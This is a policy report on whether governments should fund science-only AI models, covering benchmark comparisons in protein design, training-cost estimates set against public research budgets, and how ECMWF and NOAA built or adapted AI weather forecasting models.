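General-purpose models did better in some computer tests. An unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7 percent of the time at building a protein around a given fragment, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion, though GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored 93 percent at predicting how small molecules attach to proteins, while the specialised DiffDock-L scored 50 percent. OpenAI's models were weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence. Губайловский reports in *Claude и ChatGPT только начали работать с белками* that new Claude models predicted the sequences of little-studied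 bacterial proteins more accurately than specialised networks did.

Some of this success may come from memorisation. OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have memorised parts of the benchmarks. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 while watching its reasoning for signs of memorisation, and concluded that such models rely on recall. Ouyang adds that recent general-purpose models appear to have trained on large amounts of biological data. If so, these comparisons don't test whether human text helps with biology, because the general-purpose models trained on both human text and biological data.

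### Experiments that compare the two kinds of training

The closest thing to a direct comparison concerns in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from a few examples in the prompt. Many researchers assumed that language models develop this ability because of something special about human language. Breslow and colleagues, whose work Arc Institute summarises, found that Evo 2 also has it and did better than Qwen3 language models of similar size.

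This is a good sign for restricted models because it suggests that at least one general ability can be learned without human text. But Evo 2 and Qwen3 differ in design as well as in training data, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Learning a pattern from examples is also much easier than planning a research project.

### Giving a general agent narrow tools

Laboratories can use a general-purpose model to plan and specialised models to predict, a combination already common in chemistry and biology.

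*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports a test of this arrangement at Anthropic. Two Claude models received about 16,000 words of instructions and had 24 or 48 hours to design small proteins that would bind to 16 targets. They chose which part of each target to aim for, installed and ran open-source protein models, and returned 30 ranked designs per target. People chose the targets and ordered the laboratory tests but made no design decisions. One target gave no usable measurements. Of the 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets, 354 (27 percent) bound, and Claude found binders for 14 of those targets.

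For one target, a protein called RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound. An open competition had produced 9 binders from 245 designs. Claude's reading list included reports on the testing company's competitions, so it may have had information that the entrants lacked.

The narrow models did much of the technical work. Ten generated protein shapes, and others chose sequences and predicted which designs would bind. The agent made judgements about each target and did a lot of the labour. About two thirds of its instructions covered matters such as budgeting computer time, delegating tasks and checking results.

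The hybrid gives up the restriction, however narrow the tools are, because the agent has learned from human writing. It decides what to ask the tools, discards most of what they produce, and writes the account that people read. An inspector who looks at the final 30 designs sees the agent's selection, so Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about designs optimised for approval applies again. Claude was also connected to Slack, Google Drive and Gmail, which the tools clause in a restricted contract would forbid.

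Laboratory tests provided an independent check. The two testing companies didn't know which model had produced each sequence or how Claude had ranked it, so a persuasive explanation from Claude could not have influenced their results. But they tested only a few properties, mainly binding, and a medicine needs many others.

A buyer who wants to keep the restriction can have a person or a fixed script run the tools instead. A script can generate thousands of candidates, score them and keep the best 30, while a specialist decides where on the target to aim. Shanehsazzadeh says running such a campaign normally takes expertise and days of work coordinating software and computers. For a single target, which had a computing budget of $10,000 in Anthropic's experiment, the restriction might therefore add only a few days of a specialist's time. It would add much more time in a project that needs thousands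 of separate decisions.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would train two models of the same design and size on the same scientific data, and give only one of them general text as well. If both get the same amount of computing, the one with general text trains on less science. Matching the amount of science instead gives that model more computing. Researchers should run both versions at several model sizes to see whether the performance gap grows or shrinks with size.

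The test questions should come from measurements that were unpublished when training ended, so that neither model can succeed by recall. Both models should get the same tools and the same number of attempts, and the laboratory should not know which model produced which design. A separate experiment should compare a specialist running the restricted model with a general-purpose agent running the same model, since a government would choose between those two arrangements.

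The samples also need to be fairly large. If one model's true success rate is 19 percent and the other's is 10.9 percent, researchers would need about 300 designs from each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. The formula assumes that every design is an independent trial, which is doubtful because OpenAI's results were uneven across targets. Testing ten designs for each of 30 targets would therefore be more informative than testing 60 for each of five.

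Researchers should report the cost per success as well as the success rate. If each test costs $100, testing costs $1,000 per success for a restricted model that succeeds 10 percent of the time and $500 for a general-purpose model that succeeds 20 percent of the time. A government might pay the extra $500 for a safer system. If each test costs $1 million, the difference is $5 million per success, and the safety argument for paying it would have to be much stronger.

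## Estimating the cost and comparing it with public budgets

The computing for a training run costs as much as it costs to rent the chips for the length of the run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = total FLOP ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the 3,600 converts seconds to hours because the price is per hour. Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves, which is fairly low because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data. If the developer hasn't published the total FLOP, the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token is close enough.

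Denain and Wu assume a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which fits NVIDIA's H100 and H800 chips. They put utilisation at 15 to 35 percent for most training and the price at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The estimates below use 25 percent and $2, so a dollar buys about 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP. These estimates are rough, because the same computation would cost 4.7 times as much at 15 percent and $3.00 as at 35 percent and $1.50.

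### Three training runs

A weather model is cheap to train. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) reports that training Google DeepMind's GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 of Google's own chips. Four weeks is 672 hours, so the training used about 21,500 chip-hours, which would cost about $43,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

Evo 2 probably used more training compute than any other published biology model. Brixi and colleagues estimate that it used 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice as much as the protein model ESM3. The formula gives 2.5 million chip-hours and a cost of $5 million, with a range of about $3 million to $13 million.

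As a check, running Evo 2's roughly 2,000 H100s for three months would use 4.3 million chip-hours and cost $8.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. This would imply utilisation of about 15 percent. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts the cost of a run of only 10^24 FLOP in the "high millions of dollars". A cautious official might therefore budget $10 million for the run.

A frontier-scale run, one about as large as the biggest of its time, is harder to price because the leading companies rarely publish their totals. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $1.1 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing used for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, so a run in mid-2026 would need about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. That would cost $5.6 billion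 on the same chips. The amount of work chips do per dollar grows about 1.49-fold a year, which lowers the estimate to just under $4 billion.

Other methods give lower figures. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates and puts the most expensive run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Those estimates count only hardware wear and electricity, while a rental price also covers the owner's profit and idle time. The true cost could also be higher than $4 billion, because modern runs include a lot of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which uses chips less efficiently.

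### What the final run leaves out

The final training run is a small part of what developers spend on computing. They also pay for small experiments, failed runs and unreleased models. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. By these estimates, total research computing at the three companies cost between 4.4 and 10.4 times as much as the final runs.

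A public science programme might need less, because it can copy published methods. Evo 2's developers, for example, released their code and data. But new kinds of data still need new experiments. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* describes how the developers of EDEN, another large DNA model, compared three model designs. An ordinary language-model design scaled best, although alternatives have recently been fashionable.

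*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that chips and staff were the largest expenses for leading models. The table below assumes that the weather model needs 10 people for two years and the biology model needs 40 people for three years, at $300,000 per person per year. The frontier project needs 1,000 people for three years, at $500,000 per person per year because it would compete with AI companies for staff. The biology budget also includes 100,000 laboratory tests at $500 each.

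| Cost | Weather-sized | Biology-sized | Frontier-scale, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | $0.04 million | $5 million | $4 billion |
| Other computing, including failed runs | $0.1–0.4 million | $17–47 million | $14–38 billion |
| Staff | $6 million | $36 million | $1.5 billion |
| Data and experiments | Free public weather records | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Total | About $6 million | $110–140 million | $21–45 billion |

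Nearly all the money goes on salaries for the weather model and on chips for the frontier model. In the biology project, staff and laboratory work cost more than computing across most of the estimated range. Budgeting only for the final run would provide less than a twentieth of the money needed.

The budget for data could be much larger. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) announces a $1.8 billion effort to produce biological data for AI, including more than $500 million over five years from the US Department of Energy. The total seems to include more than $500 million that the US government had already spent on existing datasets. Even without that earlier spending, it is about 250 times the estimated cost of Evo 2's final training run.

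### How fast the costs are changing

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training grows 3.5-fold a year, up from an earlier estimate by Cottier and colleagues of 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The newer figure is consistent with other trends: dividing the fivefold growth in computing by the 1.49-fold gain in computing per dollar gives cost growth of about 3.4-fold. If costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year, the $4 billion run of 2026 would become a $49 billion run in 2028. A government that promised to stay at the frontier could not predict how much it would have to spend.

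The cost of training a model of fixed size falls by about a third each year, and data keep their value for much longer than chips do. A government that mainly wants a good genome model, and does not care about matching AI companies, can therefore save money by collecting the data first and renting the chips later.

Companies are buying computing faster than any science agency can. Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, expects the 14 largest listed data-centre operators to invest close to $750 billion of capital in 2026, up from a little under $450 billion in 2025, though not all of it is for AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, but a government would not need a whole one for a single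 run. The largest known site, with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, could finish the 2026 frontier run in about 11 weeks at 25 percent utilisation.

### When the data run out before the money

A restricted model may not be able to use $4 billion of training. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that a language model makes the best use of its computing with about 20 training tokens per parameter. If D is the number of tokens, the model should have D/20 parameters, and the usual estimate of total computing becomes

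FLOP = 6 × (D / 20) × D = 0.3 × D²

A dataset ten times as large therefore justifies 100 times as much computing. This rule comes from work on models trained on text and may not hold exactly for DNA or particle collisions. Developers can use more computing than the rule suggests by training a larger model or going through the data several times, but each additional dollar usually buys less improvement.

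ESM3 was trained on 771 billion tokens of protein data. By this rule, that much data justifies only about $400,000 of computing, though ESM3's developers used about six times as much. Biohub's newer protein model, ESMC, was trained on about 2.8 billion sequences, so the supply of protein data is large but far below frontier scale.

DNA data is more plentiful. Evo 2's 9.3 trillion tokens would justify a training run of 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $58 million and use more than ten times the compute its developers used. The frontier run would need about 91 trillion tokens. Repeating the data helps somewhat. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text.

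But counting letters of DNA overstates how much there is to learn, since genomes contain long stretches that carry little information. Brixi and colleagues found that training on raw genomes of animals, plants and other eukaryotes gave poor results, so they favoured DNA in and around genes.

In *Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models*, Munsamy, Ayres and colleagues (2026) argue that scarce and narrow public data are holding back biology models. They trained two models at each of three sizes (100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters), one on public DNA sequences and the other on the same amount of BaseData, a private collection with longer stretches of DNA. The models trained on BaseData improved faster as computing increased. Basecamp Research, which led the work, owns BaseData and has an interest in this result, but the comparison is sensible.

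The largest EDEN model used 1.95 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as Evo 2, and its main training included no human, laboratory or clinical data. It designed 33 antibacterial peptides (short proteins), and 32 worked in laboratory tests. This is encouraging for a restricted programme because the developers improved their model with better scientific data, without needing human text. BaseData can reportedly grow by more than 2 billion genes a month. At roughly 1,000 letters per gene, reaching 91 trillion letters would take over three years, and many of the later genes would probably resemble earlier ones.

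Epoch AI also thinks that data limit biology models more than computing does, and notes that the largest biology training runs are about 100 times smaller than frontier runs. Villalobos and Atanasov found in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* that biology models grew quickly from 2017 to 2021 and then slowed. A shortage of data could explain the slowdown, but so could a shortage of money, since universities build most of these models. The evidence is mixed for DNA, but data are much more clearly the limit in fields that depend on expensive measurements, such as fusion.

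### Making more data

Simulation can remove the limit on training data where the equations are known. Suppose that simulating one particle collision takes five minutes on one processor core, at two cents per core-hour. A billion collisions would then cost about $1.7 million. If each collision yields 1,000 tokens, simulating the 91 trillion tokens for a frontier run would cost about $150 million, a small addition to the total cost.

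That does not make the run worthwhile, because a simulator contains only the physics its programmers put in, and a model that already reproduces it closely has little to gain from more events. On the same assumptions, three billion collisions for CERN and Mistral's model would justify about $6 million of computing, close to the cost of Evo 2.

Suppose an automated laboratory can measure gene activity in single cells for 10 cents each and gets 2,000 useful readings per cell. A billion cells would cost $100 million and supply 2 trillion readings, enough to justify only about $2.7 million of computing, so the measurements would cost nearly 40 times as much as the training. If automation cut the price to one cent per cell, the same $100 million would buy ten times as many readings and justify $270 million of computing. Cheaper experiments could therefore quickly turn a shortage of data into a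 shortage of chips, so a government should avoid signing a long contract for either before it knows the price of a measurement.

A programme can also use spare computing to run the model instead of training it. Brixi and colleagues had Evo 2 write DNA in short pieces, generating many candidates for each piece and keeping those that other models predicted would make the DNA as accessible as desired. The designs scored steadily better as the number of candidates grew, though the scores came from computer predictions. Mathematics offers even more room for this approach, because checking a proof takes so little computing.

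### Set against public budgets

The US agency figures below are what Congress provided for the 2026 financial year, rounded.

| Programme or budget | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Weather-sized model | $6 million | Two years |
| Biology-sized model | $110–140 million | Three years |
| Frontier-scale model, 2026 | $21–45 billion | Three years |
| US Department of Energy, Office of Science | $8.4 billion | One year |
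| US National Science Foundation | $8.75 billion | One year |
| US National Institutes of Health | $48.7 billion | One year |
| Horizon Europe, the EU research programme | About €13 billion | One year, on average |
| Large Hadron Collider, machine only | 4.6 billion Swiss francs | Construction |
| Apollo | $26 billion then, over $250 billion in 2020 dollars | 1960–1973 |

Public agencies can easily afford the two smaller models. The biology project would take about half a percent of the Office of Science's budget each year for three years, and a laboratory could probably fund the weather model without asking Congress.

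The frontier project would cost $7 billion to $15 billion a year. Even the low end is most of the budget of the Office of Science, which already pays for particle accelerators, X-ray sources and supercomputers. No agency could free up that much by rearranging its grants, so the legislature would have to approve new money. The project's total cost would be similar to the €35 billion in a European proposal for a "CERN for AI". It would be several times the cost of the Large Hadron Collider but far below that of Apollo, and rich countries could afford it if they made it a priority.

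### What research returns to society

The usual argument for spending the money is that research returns many times what it costs. Jones and Summers calculate a baseline return of 13 dollars per dollar spent, assuming that the benefits arrive immediately. With a ten-year delay and the same discount rate, the return falls to about 8 dollars. After several such corrections, they conclude that it is hard to get an average return below 4 dollars, even with very conservative assumptions. Counting benefits to health and to other countries can raise the estimate above 20 dollars.

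Their method compares total growth with total spending, so it cannot separate public research from private research. *The Returns to Government R&D*, by Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens (2023), looks at public money directly. Governments may spend more on research when the economy is doing well, which would make research look more productive than it is. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore searched the postwar budget history of five US agencies for large changes in research funding that had other causes, such as the space race, and tracked business productivity over the following years.

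Productivity rose after increases in non-defence research funding, but only after a long delay. Increases in defence research funding showed no clear effect. Later estimates put the return on non-defence research at 140 to 210 percent, meaning that an extra dollar of accumulated research adds $1.40 to $2.10 to output every year. This is closer to what a government needs to know, because it measures the effect of changing a budget. But the largest budget changes came in a few episodes, and a programme to build AI models may not resemble any of them.

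Neither estimate can justify a particular project. If a government funds ten projects at $100 million each, and one produces $5 billion of benefits while the other nine produce nothing, the average return is $5 per dollar spent. A high average is a reason to fund a lot of research, but officials still have to judge which projects are likely to work. A very large project can also push up engineers' salaries and chip prices, so that some of the money pays for those increases instead of more research.

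For science-only AI, the comparison also has to include what general-purpose models would achieve anyway. The value of a restricted project is roughly

net value = (B₁ − B₂) + S − C

where B₁ is the scientific benefit with the restricted model, B₂ is the benefit scientists would get without it, S is the value of any added safety, and C is the cost. Suppose a $125 million biology model would help scientists produce $600 million of benefits, but they could get $550 million from models already on sale. The project adds only $50 million of scientific benefit, so the safety would have to be worth at least $75 million. Quoting a return of 5 dollars per dollar would hide this completely.

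At frontier scale, the safety term, S, could determine whether the project is worth its cost. If a $30 billion restricted model did no more for science than existing models, S would have to be at least $30 billion. If we value the loss from a global catastrophe at $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, the project would need to lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.03 percentage points. Someone who accepts Kumar and Garrabrant's argument might find that plausible. But the restricted model lowers the risk only if people use it in place of something more dangerous, and most of the danger would remain if companies kept building unrestricted models at the same rate.

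## Deciding whether to build or buy: what public weather agencies did

Between 2022 and 2024, technology companies developed AI weather forecasting models at their own expense and published the results. Public weather agencies, which had run their own forecasts for decades, then had to choose between building a model and getting one from a company. Their experience is the fullest test so far of whether a government has to pay for a scientific model itself. These models are also naturally restricted to science, because they learn from records of the atmosphere and need no human text.

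### How a computer forecasts the weather

A conventional forecast starts with an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, called an analysis. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which works for 35 countries, makes its analysis by combining its previous short forecast with about 60 million observations from satellites, aircraft, buoys and other sources (ECMWF, 2025). Its physics model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), then calculates how the air will move on a grid with points 9 km apart. ECMWF's *Machine learning for numerical weather prediction* gives the time step as nine minutes, so a ten-day forecast takes 1,600 steps.

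An AI model replaces the physics calculation with patterns learned from past weather. It typically takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours ahead:

x̂(t + 6) = f(x(t), x(t − 6))

Here x(t) is a long list of numbers giving the temperature, wind, humidity and so on around the globe at time t, f is the neural network, and the hat marks a prediction. The model uses its own prediction as the next input, so a ten-day forecast takes only 40 steps.

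ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940, is the default training data for most of the world's leading AI weather models, according to ECMWF's *Powering the AI weather revolution*. ECMWF makes this kind of reconstruction, called a reanalysis, by running one version of its physics model over decades of old observations, which fills the gaps between them consistently.

A trained AI model can produce a ten-day forecast in a couple of minutes on one graphics chip. The IFS takes about 30 minutes on around 50 supercomputer nodes, and ECMWF estimates that the AI models cut the energy used by a factor of roughly 1,000. That saving covers only the forecast step. Most AI models still start from an analysis that agencies make with their physics-based systems.

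### What the companies' models achieved

ECMWF researchers proposed replacing the whole physics model with a neural network in 2018, but the agencies mostly treated the idea as exploratory research, and outsiders developed it further. In February 2022 Ryan Keisler, working without an institution, published a network that beat the main US physics model. The chip company NVIDIA published its own model a week later. In November Huawei released Pangu-Weather, and its developers were the first to claim better results than ECMWF's physics model, the IFS, on most variables.

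Google DeepMind's GraphCast followed in December. *GraphCast* (2022) reports that the model forecast 90 percent of 1,380 targets, such as the temperature at a certain height five days ahead, significantly better than HRES, ECMWF's most detailed single forecast. *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of AI models during the South Asian monsoon, also uses HRES as a baseline.

GenCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, produces a range of possible forecasts, so the fair comparison is with ECMWF's ensemble, a set of 50 forecasts with slight variations. According to *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나* (Lee, 2026), a Korean review of the evidence, GenCast did better than the ensemble on 97.2 percent of 1,320 targets.

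The developers had calculated these scores themselves, and ECMWF had two reasons to doubt the early ones. Developers had started their forecasts from ERA5, which includes observations that a live forecaster would not yet have. The forecasts were also unusually smooth, which improves the usual error score. In early 2023 ECMWF began running the models live, starting from its own analysis. Both effects were real, but they did not fully account for the improvement.

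The smoothness comes from training models to minimise squared error. Suppose a storm will drop 40 mm of rain on one of two towns, with equal chances. A forecast that picks one town is right half the time and wrong about both towns the other half, so its total squared error averages 1,600 (half of 40² + 40²). A forecast of 20 mm in each town always has a total squared error of 800 (20² + 20²). Training therefore favours the second forecast, even though it describes weather that will never happen. This is why early AI models underestimated the winds in tropical cyclones and intense local rain.

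AI models also have trouble with record-breaking weather, because their training data contain nothing quite like it. Lee describes a study from May 2026 in which HRES consistently beat the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on record heat, cold and wind. An agency that chose a model by its average score could get worse forecasts on the most dangerous days.

### ECMWF built its own model

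ECMWF started a four-year machine learning project in the summer of 2023. By October it was running the first version of its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), in real time. The single-forecast version became an official service on 25 February 2025. An ensemble version with 51 forecasts followed on 1 July, according to ECMWF (2025).

The ensemble needed a different training score, one that does not reward blurring. ECMWF tried two approaches and found that the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) gave more accurate forecasts and took less computing:

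CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is what happened, X and X′ are two forecasts picked at random from the ensemble, E means the average, and a lower score is better. If half the ensemble predicts 40 mm of rain for a town and half predicts none, it scores 20 − 10 = 10 whether the town gets 40 mm or none. An ensemble that always predicts 20 mm scores 20 in either case.

The single-forecast version of AIFS was cheap to train. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that training took about three days on a European public supercomputer. The set-up it describes implies 64 chips, or about 4,600 chip-hours, which would cost around $9,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

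Keeping the model working was harder. Some time after the launch, AIFS began to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system, a fault ECMWF calls "rain pox" in its slides (ECMWF, 2026). An IFS upgrade had changed the soil moisture values in the analysis, and AIFS had learned a false relationship between wet soil and rain. ECMWF corrected the soil data and retrained the model to give soil moisture less weight. The retrained model went live on 27 August 2025.

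A larger IFS upgrade in May 2026 also affected the companies' models. In *Farewell to the external AI models*, Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026) tested five AI models on two months of the new analysis. The upgrade improved the physics forecasts and made no difference to those from Pangu-Weather and NVIDIA's FourCastNet, but it worsened those from GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and AIFS. Developers had given those three models a last round of training on ECMWF's older analyses, which normally improves forecasts but also ties a model to one version of its input data. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the old AIFS's errors in temperature near the ground grew by up to 20 percent.

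ECMWF had a prototype of the new analysis in advance, so it could add five months of the prototype data to the last stage of training. It launched the second version of AIFS with the upgrade on 12 May. This did not fully fix the problem: in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that Arctic temperature errors were still about 30 percent larger than before when measured against ECMWF's analysis, though the comparison with observations looked better. ECMWF stopped running the companies' models.

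Any scientific service that lasts for years will change its instruments and software, so the same problem would probably affect a model for a particle collider or a fusion reactor. A government that buys a finished model should therefore also buy the weights, the training code and the right to retrain it.

Payment terms need similar care. The second version of AIFS produces sharper forecasts than the first but has slightly larger average errors, and Chantry and colleagues consider it more useful. A contract that paid for the lowest average error would have rewarded the first version.

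ECMWF developed Anemoi, a shared software package for building AI weather models, with several national weather services, including the UK Met Office (AlphaGalileo, 2025). Other agencies can use the package to train their own models. The European Meteorological Society names two such models, Norway's Bris and Germany's AICON.

The in-house team has also moved into areas where the early company models did not compete. On 4 December 2026 ECMWF announced experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead. Snell (2026) reports in *AIFS-SUBS* that these forecasts match the physics system's skill from the second week to the sixth.

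### NOAA adapted Google's model

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) started with GraphCast's published weights and trained them further on its own analyses, according to NOAA's *Change Log*. It launched three AI-based systems in December 2025. The table compares them with ECMWF's, using the agencies' own figures. NOAA's figures come from CBS News' *NOAA says its new AI-driven weather models improve forecast speed and accuracy* and ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026).

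| System | Launch | Forecasts per run | Reported gain over physics models | Running cost compared with physics models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's AIFS Single | February 2025 | 1 | Up to 20 percent on many measures, including cyclone tracks | About a thousandth of the energy |
| ECMWF's AIFS ENS | July 2025 | 51 | Up to 20 percent on many measures, including surface temperature | About a thousandth of the energy |
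| NOAA's AIGFS | December 2025 | 1 | Better large-scale patterns and cyclone tracks | 0.3 percent of the computing |
| NOAA's AIGEFS | December 2025 | 31 | Forecasts stay useful for 18 to 24 hours longer | 9 percent of the computing |
| NOAA's HGEFS | December 2025 | 62, from AI and physics together | Better than either the AI or the physics ensemble alone | The whole physics ensemble plus the AI one |

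Combining the physics model with AI gave better results than AI alone, as the last row shows, which is a good reason not to switch off the physics model yet. Daryl Kleist of NOAA told CBS News that the computing figures leave out training. Kleist also said that the AI models get much of their skill by learning from analyses, many of which the older physics systems produced.

NOAA's tests also show a limit of adapting someone else's weights. The agency compared a fine-tuned GraphCast with a version of the same design trained from scratch on NOAA's analyses. Both predicted the tracks of Atlantic cyclones better than the physics model but underestimated the cyclones' strength, and NOAA found the version trained from scratch less biased. NOAA has since built a demonstration model using Europe's Anemoi software. *What is Project EAGLE?* describes training it on 45 years of ERA5 and then on four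 years of the agency's own analyses. NOAA therefore seems to be moving from adapting a company's model towards building its own.

Starting from GraphCast would violate the collider contract's requirement that training begin from random weights. That requirement would serve little purpose here, because GraphCast was trained on weather records. A weather contract could instead list approved starting models and require documentation of all their training data.

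### What companies offer in 2026

Companies have kept improving their models. In August 2026 Google released the weights of two WeatherNext models, which agencies may use for operational forecasting. It developed one of them, a cyclone model, with the US National Hurricane Center, the UK Met Office and others. On average, this model's three-day cyclone forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026). The model also corrects much of the early models' weakness in predicting storm strength, partly because its developers trained it on records of nearly 5,000 past storms.

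Running it costs little. Google now produces 1,000 scenarios for each cyclone, and one 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on one of its chips, so a full set needs under 17 chip-hours, or about $33 at $2 per chip-hour.

The National Hurricane Center used Google's AI model in 2025 when forecasting that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by September 2026 Google's track forecasts for the season were more accurate than the center's official ones in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

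Google then announced WeatherNext 3, which makes a new forecast every hour with detail down to 5 km. Google offers the forecasts through Search, Maps and its cloud services, but *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) does not mention releasing the weights. A company can charge for its newest model while giving away the previous one, so an agency that relies on open weights may always be a generation behind. Google still refers people to national agencies for official warnings.

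WeatherNext 3 learns directly from satellite images and weather station readings as well as from analyses. In *From observations to forecasts* (2026), ECMWF describes its prototype that uses no analyses at all. If this approach succeeds, agencies may eventually be able to spend less on physics models, but they will need observations as much as ever. An agency facing budget cuts should protect its satellites, buoys and weather balloons first, because losing them would damage every forecast, including the private ones meant to replace its own.

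### Four ways to get a model

| Choice | Weather example | What the government controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build in-house | ECMWF's AIFS | Training data, weights and updates | Needs permanent expert staff |
| Adapt open weights | NOAA's AIGFS | The last stage of training, and updates | Depends on what companies choose to release |
| Buy forecasts | Google's cloud forecasts | Only which forecasts it accepts | The seller can change the model or the price |
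| Fund only observations and data | ERA5 before AIFS existed | The terms for using the data | Nobody has to build the model |

A government that wants a restricted model gets the most control by building it, because its own staff choose the training data. ECMWF could do this fairly easily because it already had the archive, the experts and a daily need for forecasts. A ministry with none of these would probably do better to adapt an open-weight model, provided it can find out what data the original developer used to train it.

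A government that buys forecasts has almost no say over how the model works. This matters less for weather than it would for the design of medicines or reactors, because anyone can check a forecast within days.

Funding only data is the cheapest choice if companies then build the models, as they did in weather. But the ERA5 weather dataset is open to everyone, including developers of unrestricted AI. A government could license a new dataset with restrictions, though it would then have to detect violations in models it has no access to.

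### Would companies pay for AI in other sciences?

Companies built the leading weather models without a public contract, so they do sometimes pay for scientific AI themselves. But conditions were unusually favourable, because governments had already paid for decades of observations and for turning them into the ERA5 dataset. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan note in *ECMWF Newsletter #183* that the vast majority of AI forecasting systems depend on ERA5 and ECMWF's analyses for both training and starting their forecasts. A company that had to launch its own satellites would have needed far more revenue to justify the project.

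Training was also cheap enough that research prestige could be sufficient reward. GraphCast's final run would have cost about $43,000 at rental prices, a small sum for a large company to spend on a paper in *Science*. Evo 2's run cost over 100 times as much, and prestige alone would hardly justify a run that cost $4 billion. Google can also use better forecasts in products it already sells or supports with advertising, while a better model of particle collisions has no comparable use.

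The weather agencies' experience is therefore a good guide for sciences with a large public archive, low training costs and predictions that can be checked quickly. Protein structure prediction was similar because it also had public data. The experience applies much less to fusion, where measurements are scarce.

Weather models are also a poor test of whether companies will accept a restriction that makes their models perform worse. Leaving human text out of a forecasting model barely affects its performance, so developers had no reason to object. In drug design or materials science, a developer may get better results by adding a general-purpose model, and would probably do so unless a buyer paid for the restricted version.

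Before paying for a model, a government could find out whether companies will build a suitable one. ECMWF helped create WeatherBench, a standard dataset and test for AI forecasts released in 2020, and the first strong models arrived two years later. For another science, an agency could publish clean training data and a test with fixed rules, then wait two or three years. If companies produce good models that meet the restriction, the agency can adapt one and spend its money on maintaining it. If they produce only unrestricted models, or none, the agency has a much stronger case for building its own, and the data it needs will already exist.

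## Building public computers: the Exascale Computing Project and shared AI machines

ECMWF trained AIFS on 64 chips of an existing public supercomputer, but a government training a much larger model could need a machine that nobody has built yet. The United States has twice paid companies to develop such machines, in the 1990s to simulate nuclear weapons and later to reach exascale, at least a billion billion (10^18) arithmetic operations a second. Both programmes produced the computers, but the method may suit AI less well because companies now buy far more AI chips than any laboratory does.

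### ASCI: simulating weapons instead of testing them

The US stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992, so its weapons laboratories needed another way to check that ageing warheads would still work. In 1995 the Department of Energy set up the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) to do this largely by simulation. The laboratories calculated that useful three-dimensional simulations would take about 100 trillion operations a second, roughly 10,000 times what they had, and they wanted to reach that speed within about ten years.

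No company was likely to build such a machine unprompted. The Advanced Simulation and Computing Program's official history, *25 Years of Accomplishments* (2023), describes a supercomputer industry in disarray. Governments had cut their orders after the Cold War, and personal computers had taken over the market. Thinking Machines, a pioneer of parallel computing, went bankrupt. ASCI's managers therefore gave up on custom processors and decided to link thousands of ordinary ones, which were slower but were improving more quickly.

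Nobody had done this reliably on such a scale, so ASCI ordered a different machine for each of the three weapons laboratories, one each from Intel, IBM and Silicon Graphics. Intel's ASCI Red, which had more than 9,000 ordinary Pentium Pro processors, was the first computer to pass a trillion operations a second, and it ran for about ten years. A separate scheme, PathForward, paid companies to develop parts that they would not have funded alone but might later sell, such as fast networks between processors. The scheme also produced the Lustre file system, which is still widely used.

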